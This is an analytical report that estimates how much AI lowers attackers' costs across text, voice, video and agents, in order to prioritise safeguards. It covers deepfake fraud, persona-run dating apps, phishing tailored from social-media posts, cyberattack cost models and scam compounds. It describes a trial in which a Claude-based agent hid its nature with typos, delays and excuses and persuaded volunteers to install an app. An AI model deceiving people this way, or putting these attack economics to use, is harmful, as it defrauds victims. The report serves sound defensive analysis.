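# Misuse Uplift per Dollar: Comparing Text, Voice, Images, Video and AI Agents to Set Safeguard Priorities

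## What does it mean to judge AI misuse by its cost?

Generative AI systems produce text, speech, images and video. Agents, which are AI models that plan and carry out a sequence of actions with software tools, can also write code, probe computer networks and send messages. Fraudsters, propagandists and spies also use these systems, so governments and AI companies have to decide where to put safeguards, which are measures inside or outside an AI model that prevent misuse or make it more expensive or less harmful. One way to decide is to look at the attacker's budget. Attackers pay for labour, software, accounts and time, and AI lowers some of these costs a lot and others hardly at all. Misuse uplift per dollar is how many more successful attacks a dollar buys with an AI tool than with the best alternative.

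### A scam in four steps

On 24 March 2025 the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the firm's chief financial officer. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong police force recover over $670,000 in a scam* (2025), the sender told him to join a video conference about restructuring the regional business and to contact a partner at a law firm. A supposed lawyer then phoned, stressed that the project was confidential, and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom call with deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of the chief executive and other company officials. He sent more than US$499,000 to a money-mule account, a bank account that criminals borrow or buy to move stolen funds, and the scammers moved most of it to Hong Kong. HCAMag's *Singapore firm nearly lost $500,000 after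 deepfake video scam* reports that he realised what had happened only when they asked for another US$1.4 million. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money.

Nobody has published what the scammers spent, so we can only roughly estimate what AI saved them at each step. The WhatsApp message takes a few minutes to write, so a text generator saves very little on a single target, or somewhat more if the scammer writes poor English. The director had probably never heard the lawyer's voice, so any confident speaker could have played the part. Anyone can download a non-disclosure agreement for free. But without AI, the video call would have required actors who could pass for executives the director knew, and such actors may not exist at any price. Generated faces and voices don't remove the cost of the mule account.

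Later cases are similar. Malay Mail (2026) reported a Singapore fraud in which a WhatsApp message led to a Zoom call with deepfakes of the prime minister and other officials, and a separate scammer posed as a lawyer. The victim lost at least S$4.9 million. According to an earlier report in Malay Mail (2026), he too had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he had handed over a copy of his identity card.

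American prosecutors have described a similar mix of software and human labour on a larger scale. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reports that the defendants allegedly used AI to imitate the voices or images of executives and lawyers. One of the three mainly handled the lawyer's role himself and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Software may have altered his voice, but the persuasion still seems to have taken a person's time.

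### The basic terms

The text message, the phone call and the video call belong to different modalities. A modality is a kind of AI output or action: text, voice and other audio, images, video, or the multi-step actions of agents. The fraud as a whole is a harmful operation, which includes every step from choosing a target to gaining money, access or influence, or causing injury. Developers build and restrict modalities, but the harm to victims comes from the whole operation, and a large saving on one step may reduce the operation's total cost only slightly.

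The baseline is the cheapest way to do the same thing without the AI tool, for example by using hired labour, templates or older software. Uplift is what an attacker can do with the tool beyond what the best alternative allows.

Marginal cost is the cost of one more message, call, image or attack once the attacker has paid for the set-up. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on abuse of its own products, describes a case in which marginal costs differed widely within one operation. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the "people" were Anthropic's Claude models with invented personalities. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 users and produced about 2.36 million messages. It would take roughly 175 people, each typing two messages a minute for eight hours every day, to match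 that output. Without AI, the studio would more likely have sent fewer messages than hired them all. Another AI model produced the profile pictures, but the studio recruited gig workers for live video calls and paid them by the call.

The studio therefore needed only a little more computation for each extra text conversation, but it had to pay a person for each extra video call. The texting was close to what security researchers call a scalable attack, one whose cost barely rises with the number of people targeted. The video calls were a potential bottleneck, a step that limits how many operations an attacker can complete. AI supplied the faces on the video call in the Singapore fraud, while people did in the dating apps, so the modality that saves the most money in one operation may save nothing in another.

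Cost per success is the full cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. For example, a hypothetical attempt that costs $2 and works once in a thousand tries costs $2,000 per success, while one that costs $500 and works once in ten costs $5,000, so the less reliable method is cheaper per success. AI can help an attacker by making attempts cheaper or by making them work more often, and one can happen without the other. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models AI-enabled harm in dollars, assumes that AI draws less skilled people into the most difficult kinds of intrusion, where most of them fail. In that model, the extra attempts succeed less often than those of established attackers but still add to the total harm.

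### Two accounts of uplift

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it. Its investigators look at speed, scale and depth. For speed, they describe an intruder who went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. For scale, they describe a single French-speaking activist who pursued 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. Depth is the least clearly defined of the three, but the cases suggest it covers how far an attacker gets into a victim's systems and how much he can do with what he finds there. A Russian espionage group, for instance, stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. Anthropic mostly reports these effects in words, case by case. It has to estimate what people would have done without Claude, because it sees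 only what they did with it.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe three categories of risk. Capability uplift means that AI improves people's skills, so more of them can launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift means that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks. The third category is new risks from autonomous systems.

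Anthropic's speed and scale correspond fairly well to throughput. Capability is harder to define because it depends on whose capability one means. The French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. He may well have been unable to do this alone, but a hired specialist could perhaps have done it. When skill is for sale, a new capability for one attacker amounts to a lower price for something others could already buy. The distinction between a new capability and a lower price still matters when money could not have bought the skill, either because nobody has it or because those who do would refuse the job. A live imitation of a particular chief executive comes close to that.

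Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is that it could drastically cut the cost of stages that used to take months of expert work. They propose tracking this with a "basket of cyber goods", modelled on the basket of purchases that statisticians use to measure inflation. Evaluators would estimate how much a given AI model reduces the cost of each stage of typical attacks, then combine the results into a "cost differential score". The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is long out of date, so their method is now more useful than their results.

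Anthropic comes to a similar view from its casework. Autonomous AI reduces the skill and labour that each campaign needs, while the possible payoff stays about the same, so it becomes worthwhile to attack targets that once weren't worth the effort.

### Why the baseline matters

A technically impressive AI tool saves an attacker little money if the old method was already nearly free. For example, software that drafts a flawless non-disclosure agreement in two seconds saves nothing over a free template. A less impressive tool can save much more if it replaces many paid typists.

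Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts how many working days a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat thirteen major historical attacks without AI tools. They converted those days into dollars at a salary of $500,000. They counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of an attack's total resources, a narrower sense of the word than the one above. Weaponization, the building of the malicious code, cost an average of about $206,700, and delivering it to the victim cost an average of $15,800. On those figures, a tool that made delivery free would save less than a tenth as much as one that made weaponization free.

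That calculation depends heavily on the salary. A criminal group that pays its programmers $50,000 has one-tenth the baseline cost for the same labour, so the same AI tool saves it one-tenth as much money.

The choice between pricing one step and pricing the whole operation can matter even more. If only the Zoom call is priced, the uplift looks enormous, because faking the call without a deepfake is nearly impossible. But the scammers wanted a bank transfer, and there are older ways to get one, such as business email compromise, in which a fraudster writes to an employee from a hijacked or imitated company account and asks for a payment. *Small models, big threats* (2026) puts the losses from that fraud at $2.9 billion in 2023. Compared with a well-written email, the value of the fake video depends on how many more employees pay after seeing it and how much more they send.

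When an AI company decides whether to block a request, another baseline is what the attacker could do with other AI models. These include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Anthropic describes a platform for life-science researchers whose developers built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. In such a case, the uplift from AI in general may be large even though any one company's model adds little.

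### Ranking by realism and ranking by cost

A regulator or company with a limited budget could protect first against the most realistic AI output, or against the output that cuts attackers' costs most. Realism here means how hard it is for a person or machine to tell AI output from the genuine thing.

The strongest reason to rank by realism is that people use their eyes and ears to check who they are dealing with, and a convincing fake defeats that check. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people identified deepfakes correctly about 55.5% of the time, not much better than guessing. Realistic fakes also do damage that no attacker has to pay for, because people guilty of misconduct can dismiss authentic recordings as AI-generated. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) calls this the liar's dividend.

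The strongest reason to rank misuse by cost is that fraud and propaganda existed long before AI and were limited by the labour and skill they required. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that the main change is economic, because cheap production brings in more attackers and lets each of them retry until a fake looks right. A crude message sent to a million people can do more harm than a perfect video made for one person.

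The two rankings overlap, because a more realistic fake may succeed more often and so lower the cost per success, though how often it does so is an open question. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* points out that frameworks describing what attackers can produce do not explain why victims comply. According to the published account, the Singapore finance director became suspicious because of a second demand for money, and the account does not suggest that he noticed a flaw in the faces.

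### No standard figure

No organization publishes a standard figure for uplift per dollar, and the nearest published estimates measure other things. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, each starting from a baseline of little or no AI use. For each model, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. They then split uplift into efficacy (attacks work more often), volume (more attacks) and target (attackers can reach larger and better defended victims). In seven of the nine models, risk was higher with the AI of the time than at the baseline. These models estimate the expected yearly damage to victims, not the money attackers save. Murray and colleagues also advise against using their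 exact numbers for decisions because the field is so young.

*Small models, big threats* estimates how much computing power attackers need for operations in several modalities, including text for email fraud and disinformation, synthetic nude images for extortion, and cloned voices. These estimates help show whether an attacker could run the operations on modest hardware, but they leave out the cost of wages, stolen accounts and failed attempts.

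Comparing modalities therefore means taking the price of a tool from one source, the wage it replaces from another and the success rate from a third, often for different years, countries and kinds of victim. Reported losses cannot fill the gaps. For example, the cost of staging the Zoom call cannot be worked out from the US$499,000 that left the company's account in Singapore. Such estimates can distinguish a hundredfold saving from a twofold one, but they are too rough to distinguish twofold from threefold.

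## How can the saving that AI gives an attacker be calculated?

The saving is easiest to calculate for a single task that an attacker repeats many times, such as writing social media posts for a propaganda campaign. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares the cost of paying people to write such posts with the cost of having a language model draft them and a person check them. To price a whole operation, an analyst would also have to account for its other steps, the chance of failure and the set-up costs.

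### The cost of one post

A writer who earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour costs w/L per post. Musser took both figures from job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda outfits, which paid between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour. One outfit expected staff to write 20 to 25 comments an hour, while an older report described Twitter operators posting only five or six times an hour. Across these ranges, a post costs between $0.06 and $1.91, and averages $0.44.

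With a language model, the person reviews drafts instead of writing posts. This adds three quantities:

- a is the review speed-up, or how many times faster a person can prompt for and check a draft than write a post.
- IC is the inference cost, or the price of the computation that produces one draft.
- p is the usable share, or the fraction of drafts that are good enough to post, perhaps after a light edit.

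Each draft costs w/(aL) in wages and IC in computation. The team needs 1/p drafts on average to get one usable post, so AI lowers the cost per post when

(w/(aL) + IC) / p < w/L

For example, with Musser's averages of $0.44 for w/L and $0.01 for IC, and assumed values of a = 6 and p = 0.5, checking a draft costs about $0.073 in wages, or $0.083 including computation. Each usable post takes two drafts on average, so it costs about $0.17, a saving of 62%. The 62% is an illustration based on Musser's averages, not one of his results.

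Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. On average, AI became cheaper than human writers once about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. Because wages make up most of the cost, AI saves money roughly when a exceeds 1/p. Someone who reviews four times as fast as he writes would therefore still save money if he threw away almost three drafts in four. When 75% of drafts were usable, the expected saving was a little over 67%, or about $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. A highly reliable model could save up to 70%.

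The weakest input is a. Musser found no measurements of propagandists, so he assumed a range from 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers using AI coding tools. Nearly all the uncertainty about the break-even point comes from that range. Musser's model also leaves out the quality of the text. Investigators often recognise propaganda by its clumsy language or by text that many accounts have copied, and a language model avoids both, so the benefit to a propagandist may be larger than the saving in wages.

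### What cheaper models change

AI companies charge by the token, a short chunk of text, and Musser assumed 40 tokens per post. At GPT-4's 2023 price, a draft cost $0.0024. He allowed for up to ten times that cost in case propagandists ran models on their own hardware.

The median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, at $0.50 per million output tokens in October 2026. At that price, a 40-token draft costs $0.00002, which is 1/120 of what it cost with GPT-4 in 2023.

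This makes little difference to the worked example. The cost of a usable post falls from about $0.17 to $0.15, and the saving rises from 62% to 67%. Even free computation would save no more than that, because the reviewer's wage accounts for almost all of the remaining cost.

Better models increase the saving more than cheaper ones do, because they raise p. If every draft were usable, the saving in the example would reach 83%. If the drafts were so reliable that the propagandist stopped checking them, each post would cost $0.00002 instead of $0.44, about 22,000 times less. In 2023, Musser expected most operators to keep a human reviewer, except in campaigns that only aim to distract people, where the quality of a single post hardly matters.

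Legitimate buyers have used much of the fall in AI prices to move to better models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year. The average price that buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because they kept moving to newer and more capable models. Nobody has comparable data on criminals. If they behave in the same way, their spending per token falls slowly while the share of the output they can use rises.

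### From one step to a whole operation

Musser's percentages apply only to writing. He points out that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the posts. To see what a saving on one step does to the whole budget, let s be that step's share of the total cost and let k be how many times cheaper AI makes it. Then

new cost / old cost = 1 − s + s/k

The term 1 − s is the share of the budget that AI does not affect. Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

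Suppose a step takes 87% of an operation's budget and AI makes it 100 times cheaper. The operation's new cost is 0.13 + 0.0087, or about 14% of the old one, so the operation becomes about 7 times cheaper. Making the step free would only raise that to 7.7 times. If the step takes 5% of the budget, making it cheaper can save at most 5%.

In the propaganda example, a 62% saving makes writing 2.6 times cheaper. If writing is half of the campaign's budget, the whole campaign costs 31% less. If writing is only a fifth of the budget, the campaign costs 12% less, and even the 22,000-fold saving from dropping human review would cut the total by just 20%, which is less than the 62% saving achieves when writing is half the budget.

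The formula assumes that the attacker keeps the same plan and pays less for it. But the attacker may change the plan, for example by sending far more messages because each one costs almost nothing. The calculation therefore also has to include how often attempts succeed and how many victims there are.

### The chance of success

Suppose AI multiplies the cost of an attempt by c and its chance of success by m. The cost per success is then multiplied by c/m, so the attacker gets m/c times as many successes per dollar. The uplift per dollar is m/c. If attempts with AI cost 38% as much and succeed equally often, the uplift is 2.6. If they succeed half as often, it is 1.3. If they succeed less than 38% as often, it is below 1, and the attacker would have done better without AI.

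The total cost of an operation is the sum of the costs of its steps, but its chance of success has to be calculated by multiplication. Murray and colleagues calculate the chance that a cyberattack succeeds by multiplying the chances of its steps, each conditional on the step before. If an attack has three steps that work 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, it succeeds 8.1% of the time. Perfecting the first step raises that to 9%, while improving the last step from 10% to 20% raises it to 16.2%. A step that takes up a tiny part of the budget can therefore have a large effect on the chance of success per dollar. The deepfake video call in the Singapore fraud may have been such a step.

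In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev (2024) make a similar point about criminal suppliers. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, may get its phishing infrastructure, malicious software and "customer service" from three different groups, and the least reliable group limits the whole business. Garg and Dev expect AI to let gangs do more of this work themselves, which would cut some of their expenses and leave fewer partners who could fail.

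A low success rate is only a minor obstacle when attempts are cheap. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues observe in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model hallucinated a flaw, the attacker loses only 10% of the potential value. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents that attack very many different victims, which can be profitable even if few attempts succeed.

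This reasoning works only if failures cost little. A failed attempt can alert a bank, expose the attacker's method to defenders or get an account banned, which the attacker must then pay to replace. The cost of an attempt should include these losses. Herley states in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that an attack is profitable only if the average gain over all attempts, including the failures, exceeds the full cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money.

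### Fixed costs and the number of victims

An attacker pays some costs only once, such as those of adapting a model to a task or finding a flaw in a program. In Musser's model, full automation saves about $0.43 per post, so a propagandist who spends $600 adapting a model recovers the money after about 1,400 posts. Recovering the $4.6 million cost of training a new model would take 10.7 million posts.

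Those figures compare AI with human writers, which may be the wrong baseline. Musser also compared a newly trained model with an open-weight model adapted for $600, with human reviewers in both cases. Training a new model paid for itself only after about 410 million posts. He concluded that even governments with large propaganda programmes have little economic reason to train their own models for the purpose. Open-weight models also limit how much a company can raise propagandists' costs by monitoring its own users.

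For hacking, Carlini and colleagues put fixed costs and victims into one equation:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

AI can improve any of the three terms for an attacker. As an invented example, suppose a program has 10,000 users and a hacker can earn $0.50 from each of them, or $5,000 in total. He ignores the program if an exploit costs $20,000 to develop, but if AI lowers that cost to $500, he makes a profit of $4,500. A program with 10 million users would have been worth attacking at either cost. This is why Carlini and colleagues worry about the "long tail" of little-used software. Its users have been fairly safe, even when the software is full of simple flaws, because there are too few of them to make an attack worth a skilled person's time.

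AI can also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware attackers usually treat every victim alike because they can't afford to study a million hard drives. A language model could read each victim's files and look for whatever that person would pay most to protect. Carlini and colleagues built working versions of several such attacks, although some were still too expensive to run widely at 2025 prices.

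The argument only requires that some targets are unprofitable to attack with human labour but profitable to attack with a model. The model doesn't have to be better at hacking than an expert.

### Scalable and targeted attacks

Herley's work, which predates generative AI, explains why so few people experience a determined attack. He asked why in his 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, which starts from the fact that nearly two billion people used the internet, many of them carelessly, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year.

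His answer depends on how costs grow with the number of targets. Spam and computer viruses are scalable attacks. In a non-scalable or targeted attack, each target takes some effort, so the cost rises in proportion to their number. Spear-phishing, which uses information about a particular person to deceive them, is non-scalable, as are most confidence tricks. A "Nigerian prince" scam begins as mass email, but once somebody replies, a human scammer has to spend time manipulating them.

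A targeted attacker therefore has to find victims who are worth the effort. Suppose an attempt costs $50 and a success brings $1,000. He breaks even if one attempt in 20 succeeds. If only one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim, he can't choose people at random. Herley shows that the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). Such signs are very hard to find. For comparison, Herley notes that even after decades of research, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women who have breast cancer than among those who don't.

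Suppose a language model does the research and writes the messages, and the cost of an attempt falls from $50 to $0.50. The attacker then breaks even with one success in 2,000 attempts. By the same formula, he only needs a sign that is 5 times more common among profitable victims. Even a job title might be enough. Cheaper attempts also make it profitable to target people with less money, which increases the number of profitable victims.

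The attack is still not scalable by Herley's definition, because the cost of computation rises with each additional target, but it rises so slowly that the attacker can behave almost as if the attack were scalable. Carlini and colleagues write that attackers used to choose between reaching many people with a crude attack and reaching a few with a careful one, and that AI may let them reach many people with careful attacks.

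Herley also gives a reason why the gain may be smaller than the arithmetic suggests. Stealing a bank password is much easier than keeping the money, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover the fraud. Thieves therefore need money mules to receive the stolen funds and send them on in a form that can't be reversed, and each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. He also cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million, even though sending messages was already almost free. If the supply of mules stays the same, AI that finds ten times as many willing victims will not produce ten times as many completed thefts.

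### DeepMind's "cost collapse" argument

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to apply this kind of reasoning to hacking as a whole. In their "cost collapse" argument, attackers with less money could afford complex attacks once AI automates the most expensive stages, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software.

They drew their "basket" of typical attacks from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, and from data on other incidents. They chose seven types, including phishing, malicious software, denial of service (flooding a website with traffic) and attacks through previously unknown flaws. They favoured types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, so the basket is not a random sample of cybercrime.

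They then used their 10% threshold and the expert estimates for thirteen historical attacks to identify bottlenecks. Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. "Actions on objectives", what the intruder does once inside, took 18%, and delivery of the malicious code took 8%.

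The share-of-cost formula limits how much any one of these savings could lower the total cost of an attack. If AI made weaponization free, the cost of the average attack would fall by a factor of about 1.6. If reconnaissance and actions on objectives also became free, it would still fall by a factor of less than 4. To cut the total cost tenfold, AI would have to remove at least 90% of it, which means helping with nearly every phase. This is a reason to watch agents, which can work through many phases in a row, more closely than tools that do one task well. These figures assume that the attacker could have hired the experts without AI.

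The framework mixes evidence of very different quality. The 12,000 cases are records of real attempts to use AI, but they don't show how much it saved the attackers. The shares of cost are judgments that one or two experts made for each attack and colleagues then reviewed. Rodriguez and colleagues directly measured only how many of 50 hacking challenges a model could solve. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11, and did better at avoiding detection (40%) than at exploiting flaws (about 6%).

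The "cost differential score" is still a proposal. Rodriguez and colleagues list the inputs it would need, such as how long the AI takes compared with a person and how reliably it succeeds, but they published no score in dollars. Their chart of "potential cost reduction" relies on the challenge results. A solve rate is similar to p in Musser's inequality, and estimating cost from it also requires the price of the attempts, the time spent checking them and the wage of the person the AI replaces.

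### Percentages, dollars and harm

There are several ways to rank the results of this calculation. The table compares three imaginary attacks. "Added harm per dollar" is the harm to victims for each dollar the attacker spends with AI, minus the harm for each dollar he spends without it. The assumed harm from one successful attack is $300 for the text scam, $500,000 for the video-call fraud and $2 million for the network intrusion.

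| Attack (invented figures) | Cost per success without AI | Cost per success with AI | Percentage saved | Dollars saved | Added harm per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text scam | $100 | $10 | 90% | $90 | $27 |
| Video-call fraud | $5,000 | $3,000 | 40% | $2,000 | $67 |
| Network intrusion | $200,000 | $100,000 | 50% | $100,000 | $10 |

The text scam comes first by percentage, the intrusion by dollars saved and the video-call fraud by added harm per dollar.

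Real estimates can disagree in the same way. In the survey of Google's experts, weaponization took 36% of an attack's resources and actions on objectives took 18%. In dollars, however, actions on objectives averaged $525,000 and weaponization about $207,000. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers reached thousands of organisations through a software update, caused this reversal. Without it, the average for actions on objectives drops to $16,500.

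In the cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues, AI also affected the number of attacks differently from their quality. With the AI of 2025, a data-breach scenario had one of the two largest increases in the number of attacks, but each attack was no more likely to succeed. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small companies but hardly changed the number targeting large ones. Language models playing the part of experts produced most of these estimates. Human experts also assessed one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and expected a much larger increase in harm than the language models did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

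The percentage saved shows how much AI has changed a particular kind of attack. The dollars saved better indicate who can now afford it, since a fall from $200,000 to $100,000 lets in new attackers, while a fall from $100 to $10 probably doesn't. Added harm per dollar is the most relevant of the three measures for deciding where to put safeguards, but it's also the hardest to estimate, because it requires a success rate and an estimate of harm as well as two costs. It can also be misleading when victims are scarce. The video-call fraud in the table does the most damage per dollar, but only as long as the attacker can find another company with $500,000 to lose and another mule account to receive the money.

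## How much does generated text save in scams, phishing and propaganda?

A language model can save an attacker the labour of writing a message, tailoring it to one person, or keeping up a conversation for weeks. The last is probably the largest saving, because an attacker can copy an old message for free, but until recently only a person could answer a stranger's texts every day for a month. How much money this is worth to the attacker depends on how much he was paying that person and how much he spends to find each target.

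### Writing one message

Musser estimates that a propagandist who needs thousands of different posts can save up to about 70% of the cost of writing them. A phishing gang needs far less text. If it pays a freelancer $50 for one fake bank email and sends it to 100,000 people, using a model that writes the email for free would save $50 on the whole campaign, or a twentieth of a cent per recipient.

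The saving is larger when the attacker doesn't speak the victim's language, because the alternative is to hire someone who does. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had worked in Southeast Asia's scam compounds, where workers use ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Anthropic describes a China-based operation against Uyghurs in Syria. The operator spoke no Arabic and used Claude to draft recruitment messages in Syrian dialect and translate the replies as they came in.

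### Tailoring a message to one person

Spear-phishing used to take time because somebody had to read about the target first. *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, a 2023 cost-benefit analysis, predicted that automating this research would make spear-phishing nearly as quick as untargeted phishing.

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, built a system that writes phishing emails based on a target's Instagram posts. They collected posts from 200 public accounts. A model picked out names, interests, relationships and recent events, combined one such detail with one of seven ploys, such as impersonation or a fake offer, and imitated the target's way of writing. Ten to fifteen posts per person were enough. Five models produced 17,916 emails this way. An email typically contained only one or two real details about the target, and the model made up most of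 the rest.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues put the cost at $0.002 to $0.004 per email. Their own data imply a higher cost for GPT-4, about $0.012. It read 553 tokens and wrote 208 on average, and they quote prices of $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. The cost would fall to $0.0004 at the $0.50 per million that CostBench lists for GPT-6 Luna's output, if input is priced the same. These figures exclude collecting the posts and sending the email, but even the highest is less than 1% of the $2 that an attacker would pay someone on $6 an hour for twenty minutes of research.

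That doesn't make phishing hundreds of times cheaper, because the attacker also has to deliver the email and could have sent a template instead. The table uses an invented delivery cost of $0.10. Its success rates come from older research cited by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, in which details from a target's social network raised success from 16% to 72%. The table also assumes that AI tailors emails as well as a person does.

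| Type of email | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | $0.10 | 16% | $0.63 |
| Tailored by hand | $2.10 | 72% | $2.92 |
| Tailored by AI | $0.11 | 72% | $0.16 |

AI tailoring is about 19 times cheaper per success than tailoring by hand, but only 4 times cheaper than the template. The uplift per dollar is 4 because the template is the cheapest baseline here. Real campaigns succeed much less often than this, but the result depends only on the ratio between the success rates. If tailoring only doubled the success rate, the uplift would be 1.8.

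The weakest assumption is that AI-tailored emails work as well as expert-written ones. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues showed screenshots of emails to 70 people, who rated how suspicious each one looked on a five-point scale. The AI emails averaged 2.75, real phishing emails 4.44 and harmless office emails about 3. But the researchers sent none of the AI emails, and the raters were not the people the emails were written for and had no link to click. The real phishing emails came from a database of reported attacks, which probably contains few emails that fooled everyone who received them.

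Field trials come closer to a real attack. In an experiment described in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Czybik and colleagues sent AI-written spear-phishing emails, based on web searches, to around 7,700 people and counted clicks. A click doesn't amount to a theft, because the victim must still enter a password and the thief must still turn it into money.

Heiding and co-authors accounted for that gap in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They sent participants control emails, emails by human experts, fully automated AI emails and hybrids of the last two. They then estimated each method's profit for different shares of clicks that lead to revenue, including the cost of building the AI tool. For a target group of about 5,000 people, such as a medium-sized company, AI was more profitable than human experts whatever share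 of clicks led to revenue. However, many phishing gangs would not have hired an expert, so this comparison does not show how much AI saves them.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues conclude that attackers' main difficulty is now delivering messages, which includes getting past spam filters. If so, further falls in the price of text will make little difference to phishing. By the table's figures, free text would lower the cost per success only from 16 cents to 14.

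### Sustaining a conversation for weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts a stranger online over weeks or months and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Many of the people who write the messages are trafficking victims whom criminal syndicates hold in guarded compounds.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of these scams from 2022 to 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers divide the scam into three stages. In the "hook", workers message large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. In the "line", they build trust through daily conversation. In the "sinker", senior staff take over and extract the money.

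They mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that survivors had sketched and staffing figures that personnel staff had confirmed. In that division, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line, where the work is mostly text and follows scripts. The other 13% handled the sinker, management, money laundering and the technical systems.

The talking may account for much less than 87% of the costs, because the staff who do it are the syndicate's lowest paid, and some are in debt to it. A model that did all the talking for free would make the scam almost eight times cheaper if talking accounted for 87% of the costs, but only 1.7 times cheaper if it accounted for 40%. However, an AI would also remove some of the costs of recruiting, housing, feeding and guarding these workers, and of paying for protection from local authorities. Gressel and colleagues do not give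 the accounts needed to calculate the true share, and one division may not be typical.

The syndicates already use AI, mainly to help their workers. The researchers asked about AI in 34 interviews from late 2024 onward, and every insider said ChatGPT was part of the daily work. Workers paste in a victim's messages and ask for a reply, or have the model rewrite a rough draft in a different tone, such as an upper-class one. Fewer than 35% of these insiders described more ambitious uses, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main reason was that trafficked labour still cost less than paying for a model.

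#### The seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could build trust on its own by asking volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent summarised each day's chat for later reference, split its replies into short bursts, added typing errors and waited before answering. It could also restart the conversation when a volunteer went quiet. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

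Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's. They also reported trusting the AI more than the human (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. A few suspected it during the week but accepted its excuses. Once they knew one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one.

This striking result comes from a very small sample. The percentages represent ten people who agreed to the AI's request and four who agreed to the human's, so the difference would have disappeared if three fewer had agreed to the AI's and three more to the human's. Another ten people enrolled but dropped out. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app from the AI and a puzzle game from the human, which may explain part of the gap.

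The trial's human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs. A scam worker with months of practice, a quota and the threat of a beating might do better. Installing a free app for a study partner is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. The trial shows that a 2025 model could keep up a friendship by text for a week without most people noticing it was a model, but it gives a poor estimate of how much better the model would be than a scammer.

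Volunteers described the AI as attentive and always interested in them, which is probably why it succeeded. This matters more for costs than the exact percentages, because human attention is expensive. A worker with thirty victims must divide their attention among them, while a model can give each victim as much as they want for a little more computation.

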